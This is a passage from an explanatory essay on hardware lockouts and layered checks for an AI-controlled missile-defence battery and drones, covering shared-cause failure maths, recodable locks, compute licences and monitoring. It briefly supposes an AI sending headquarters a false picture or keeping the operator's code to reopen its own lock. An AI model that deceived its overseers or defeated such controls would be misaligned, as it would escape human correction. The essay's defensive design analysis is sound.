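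Organisations already protect important signing keys with cards held by several people. The master key for the internet's root name system, for example, is in secure hardware that requires cards from at least three of seven officers. A battery could require cards from two of three people. If each cardholder is available 90 percent of the time, at least two of the three will be available about 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if the order always requires the same two people. These figures assume that absences are unrelated, but a single strike on headquarters could remove all three cardholders.

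*Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* (Forden, 2019), a Sandia study, proposes protecting a nuclear weapon's decryption key by having the weapon generate it each time it is needed. Some memory chips start up with a pattern of ones and zeros that depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The pattern is almost the same each time, but nobody can predict it, so a circuit can derive the key from it without ever storing the key. Headquarters would encrypt each order for that one weapon and sign it with headquarters' own key, so a computer relaying the order could not read it or forge another.

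The scheme was only a proposal, and Forden notes that engineers still need to show whether such circuits remain stable over a weapon's lifetime. He also acknowledges that the scheme would not stop hackers from misleading leaders about whether an attack was under way. The battery has the same problem, because if the AI sends headquarters a false picture of the sky, the officers there may sign an order that is authentic but mistaken.

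### How much a second check adds

The technician's inspection and the lieutenant's separate display could each stop the crew from making a bad reset. Suppose each check fails to do so with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.01 and the failures are independent, both checks fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a number called β (beta). It represents the proportion of a check's failures that come from a cause that defeats the other check too. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

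```
P ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp
```

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers a single cause that defeats both. If β is 0.1, the calculation is:

```
P ≈ (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01
  = 0.000081 + 0.001
  ≈ 0.0011
```

This is about 11 times the figure for unrelated failures, although only one failure in ten has a shared cause. Almost all the remaining risk comes from that cause, so a third check exposed to it adds very little:

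| Checks | β | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two, unrelated | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Three, all exposed to the shared cause | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Two, better separated | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Two, always failing together | 1 | 0.01 |

The third check reduces the risk by about 7 percent, while reducing β to 0.01 cuts it by about 80 percent. A third check would help much more if it did not share the cause. If it also failed once in a hundred times, but independently of the first two, it would reduce the probability to about one in 90,000.

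In the battery, the shared causes could be ordinary. The technician might read the daily codes from a list that the AI's computer had printed. The camera and the receiver might use the same generator or the same clock. The lieutenant and the technician might both have read the AI's explanation before they started. Giving the technician a code list from headquarters would probably add more protection than asking a third person to sign the form.

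The figures are assumptions, and β is especially uncertain when one AI checks another. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. An AI monitor can examine far more activity than a person, but if it was trained much like the system it monitors, both may miss the same problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection intended to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. The layers are less effective at this the more often they would fail together.

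The model also works poorly for deliberate attacks. An intruder who knows how the battery works will look for a single method that defeats both checks, so β may be close to 1. Physical separation still helps, because the intruder has to interfere with the camera, the cabinet and the launcher as well as the network.

### Platforms with nobody on board

A crew can walk to a launcher, but nobody can turn a key on a drone in flight or an uncrewed boat at sea. The simplest solution is to leave the weapon locked until the platform returns to base, where a technician can inspect it. A drone might lose the use of its weapon for a few hours, but a boat on a long patrol could lose it for weeks.

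A mechanical lock that accepts a code remotely would be a compromise. Sandia National Laboratories built one for computers in 1998, based on the strong links in nuclear weapons. Sandia's *‘World’s smallest combination lock’ promises to foil even the best computer hacker* describes a chip about the size of a shirt button, with six code wheels each less than a third of a millimetre across. Sandia made the first working units that July and hoped to have a commercial version in about two years.

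*The Recodable Locking Device*, an article on the lock's design, illustrates the mechanism with three wheels and the code 839. Each wheel has one deep slot and several shallow ones. The owner sets the code by turning the wheels away from their zero positions. To open the lock, the user sends pulses that turn the first wheel eight notches, the second three and the third nine. The deep slots then line up beneath three tabs on a sliding bar. The bar drops into them, which opens a shutter between a light source and a detector and lets a signal through. If any wheel is one notch out, the bar meets a shallow slot and the shutter stays closed.

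Six wheels allow a million possible codes, and one wrong entry locks the device. Only the owner can then reset it, through a second set of electrical connections that is inaccessible from the user's side. The code exists only as the positions of the wheels, so malicious software cannot find it in the computer's memory.

On a drone, the lock could sit between the AI's computer and the weapon, with the owner's connections accessible only at base. An AI guessing the code at random would have one attempt, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if the operator's code reached the lock through the AI's radio software, the AI could keep a copy and use it if the lock tripped again. To prevent this, the owner would need to set a new code before each flight and allow only one remote reset, or encrypt the code so that only a device beside the lock could read it.

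Even then, the code would confirm only that the operator had approved the reset. Nobody would have inspected the drone, and the operator's information would still have arrived by radio. This is better than letting the AI unlock the weapon by itself, but weaker than a reset at base.

The lock's developers also wanted it to check software. Larry Dalton, a manager at Sandia, suggested fitting it to radiation therapy machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Key to Locking Out Hackers*. The machine's program would build up a "faithful execution number" as it worked through the steps of a treatment. If the program missed a step or ran one out of order, the number would be wrong and the lock would keep the X-ray generator off.

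This might have prevented the second Yakima overdose, in which the Therac-25's program skipped its check of the turntable, if the check had supplied part of the number. It might not have prevented the overdoses at Tyler, because the program there apparently had no check comparing the beam with the turntable, and no one can tell from a number that programmers left out a check they should have written. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, found this use more compelling than protecting websites, which have to let visitors in.

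An AI model may not follow a fixed sequence of steps, so the number would have to come from conventional software around it. The required checks (the date of the codes, the camera's reading and the technician's test result) could each supply one digit. No program on the drone should hold the whole number in advance, because a program that did could open the lock without doing the checks. Nuclear weapon designers keep the unique signal out of their computers for a similar reason.

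Researchers have also proposed AI chips that need a licence to run, in the form of a signed message allowing a certain amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and stop or slow down at zero unless another licence had arrived. This is fail-safe in that a lost message leads to a stop, but an enemy could also stop the chip by jamming the radio. The arrival of a licence would show only that the issuer had sent one. Licensing would control the AI's computer and not the weapon's firing power, so it could supplement the latch but not replace it.

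A flaw in the chip's built-in software might also let someone turn back the counter. Forden's unbuilt design for checking nuclear warheads uses a mechanical counter instead. Microscopic gears move each time someone switches on the circuit, and after a set number of uses, such as 10,000, they push a rod that breaks the circuit's connections. The owner then has to send the warhead back to an assembly plant. A drone could use a similar counter to limit the number of remote resets between inspections.

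### Delay during an attack

Fully resetting the battery might take 12 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 100 seconds. If one appeared at that distance during the inspection, it would reach the airfield long before the launcher was ready, and people could die because the crew had followed the procedure.

The seriousness of this objection depends on when the trip occurs. If attacks come at random about once a day, one will begin during a given 12-minute lockout about 0.8 percent of the time. Waiting is easy to justify at that level of risk if the battery has just nearly fired at a transport plane. During a raid, however, another missile may be almost certain to arrive within those 12 minutes. Officers should decide in advance what to do in each case, because a crew under attack will have little time to weigh the risks.

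Locking out less of the system could reduce the delay. The battery tripped because of how the AI identified aircraft, so the latch could disconnect the AI and leave the crew a separate firing switch. The lieutenant could then use the identification receiver and the camera to choose targets manually. The crew would probably stop fewer missiles than the AI and might misidentify an aircraft under pressure, but the airfield would keep some protection while the technician worked.

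The crew could also have an override behind a seal, which the lieutenant may break only during an attack. It would restore the AI's firing power immediately, without an inspection. The AI might then select another friendly aircraft as a target, so headquarters should warn friendly pilots to stay away. A broken seal is easy to notice afterwards, and replacing it should require the full inspection. If replacement seals were kept at the command post, the crew could soon start using the override as the normal reset.

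When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Half an hour is reasonable for examining a training run, because interrupting one mainly costs money. It would be far too long during a missile attack, but the same default works for an ordinary trip of the lockout, where the battery stays locked unless someone can explain what caused the trip.

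### Nuisance trips

If the battery keeps tripping unnecessarily, its crew will look for ways around the latch. Someone might copy the key, keep it at the launcher or join the latch's contacts with a wire. A strict procedure can make this more likely, because the crew loses 12 minutes to each unnecessary trip.

Designers can reduce the number of false trips by requiring sensors to agree. Suppose the battery tracks 200 aircraft a day, and each of three sensors has a 2 percent chance of wrongly demanding a trip for any one of them. Suppose also that each sensor misses 1 percent of genuine dangers:

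| Arrangement | False trips per day | Genuine dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4 | 1 in 100 |
| Three sensors, any one can trip the battery | About 12 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three sensors, two must agree | About 1 every 4 days | About 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree gives fewer false trips and fewer missed dangers than a single sensor. As with the two checks on a reset, this holds only if the errors are unrelated. Heavy jamming could confuse all three sensors at once and cause repeated trips during an attack, when the crew would be most tempted to bypass the latch.

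The crew also needs to find out why the false trips happen. OpenAI recommends storing records of its agents' activity where nobody can alter them, for example in storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The battery could store a similar record of every trip, its cause and the time of the reset, using data from the latch rather than the AI. If half the trips came from one faulty antenna, replacing it would improve safety more than reminding the crew to follow the procedure.

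A wire across the latch's power contact would not show up in the latch's records, because the latch would still open and close normally. To find such a wire, a technician has to trip the battery on purpose, with no interceptors loaded, and measure the voltage in the firing circuit. If the circuit still has firing power after the latch has opened, something has bypassed the lockout.
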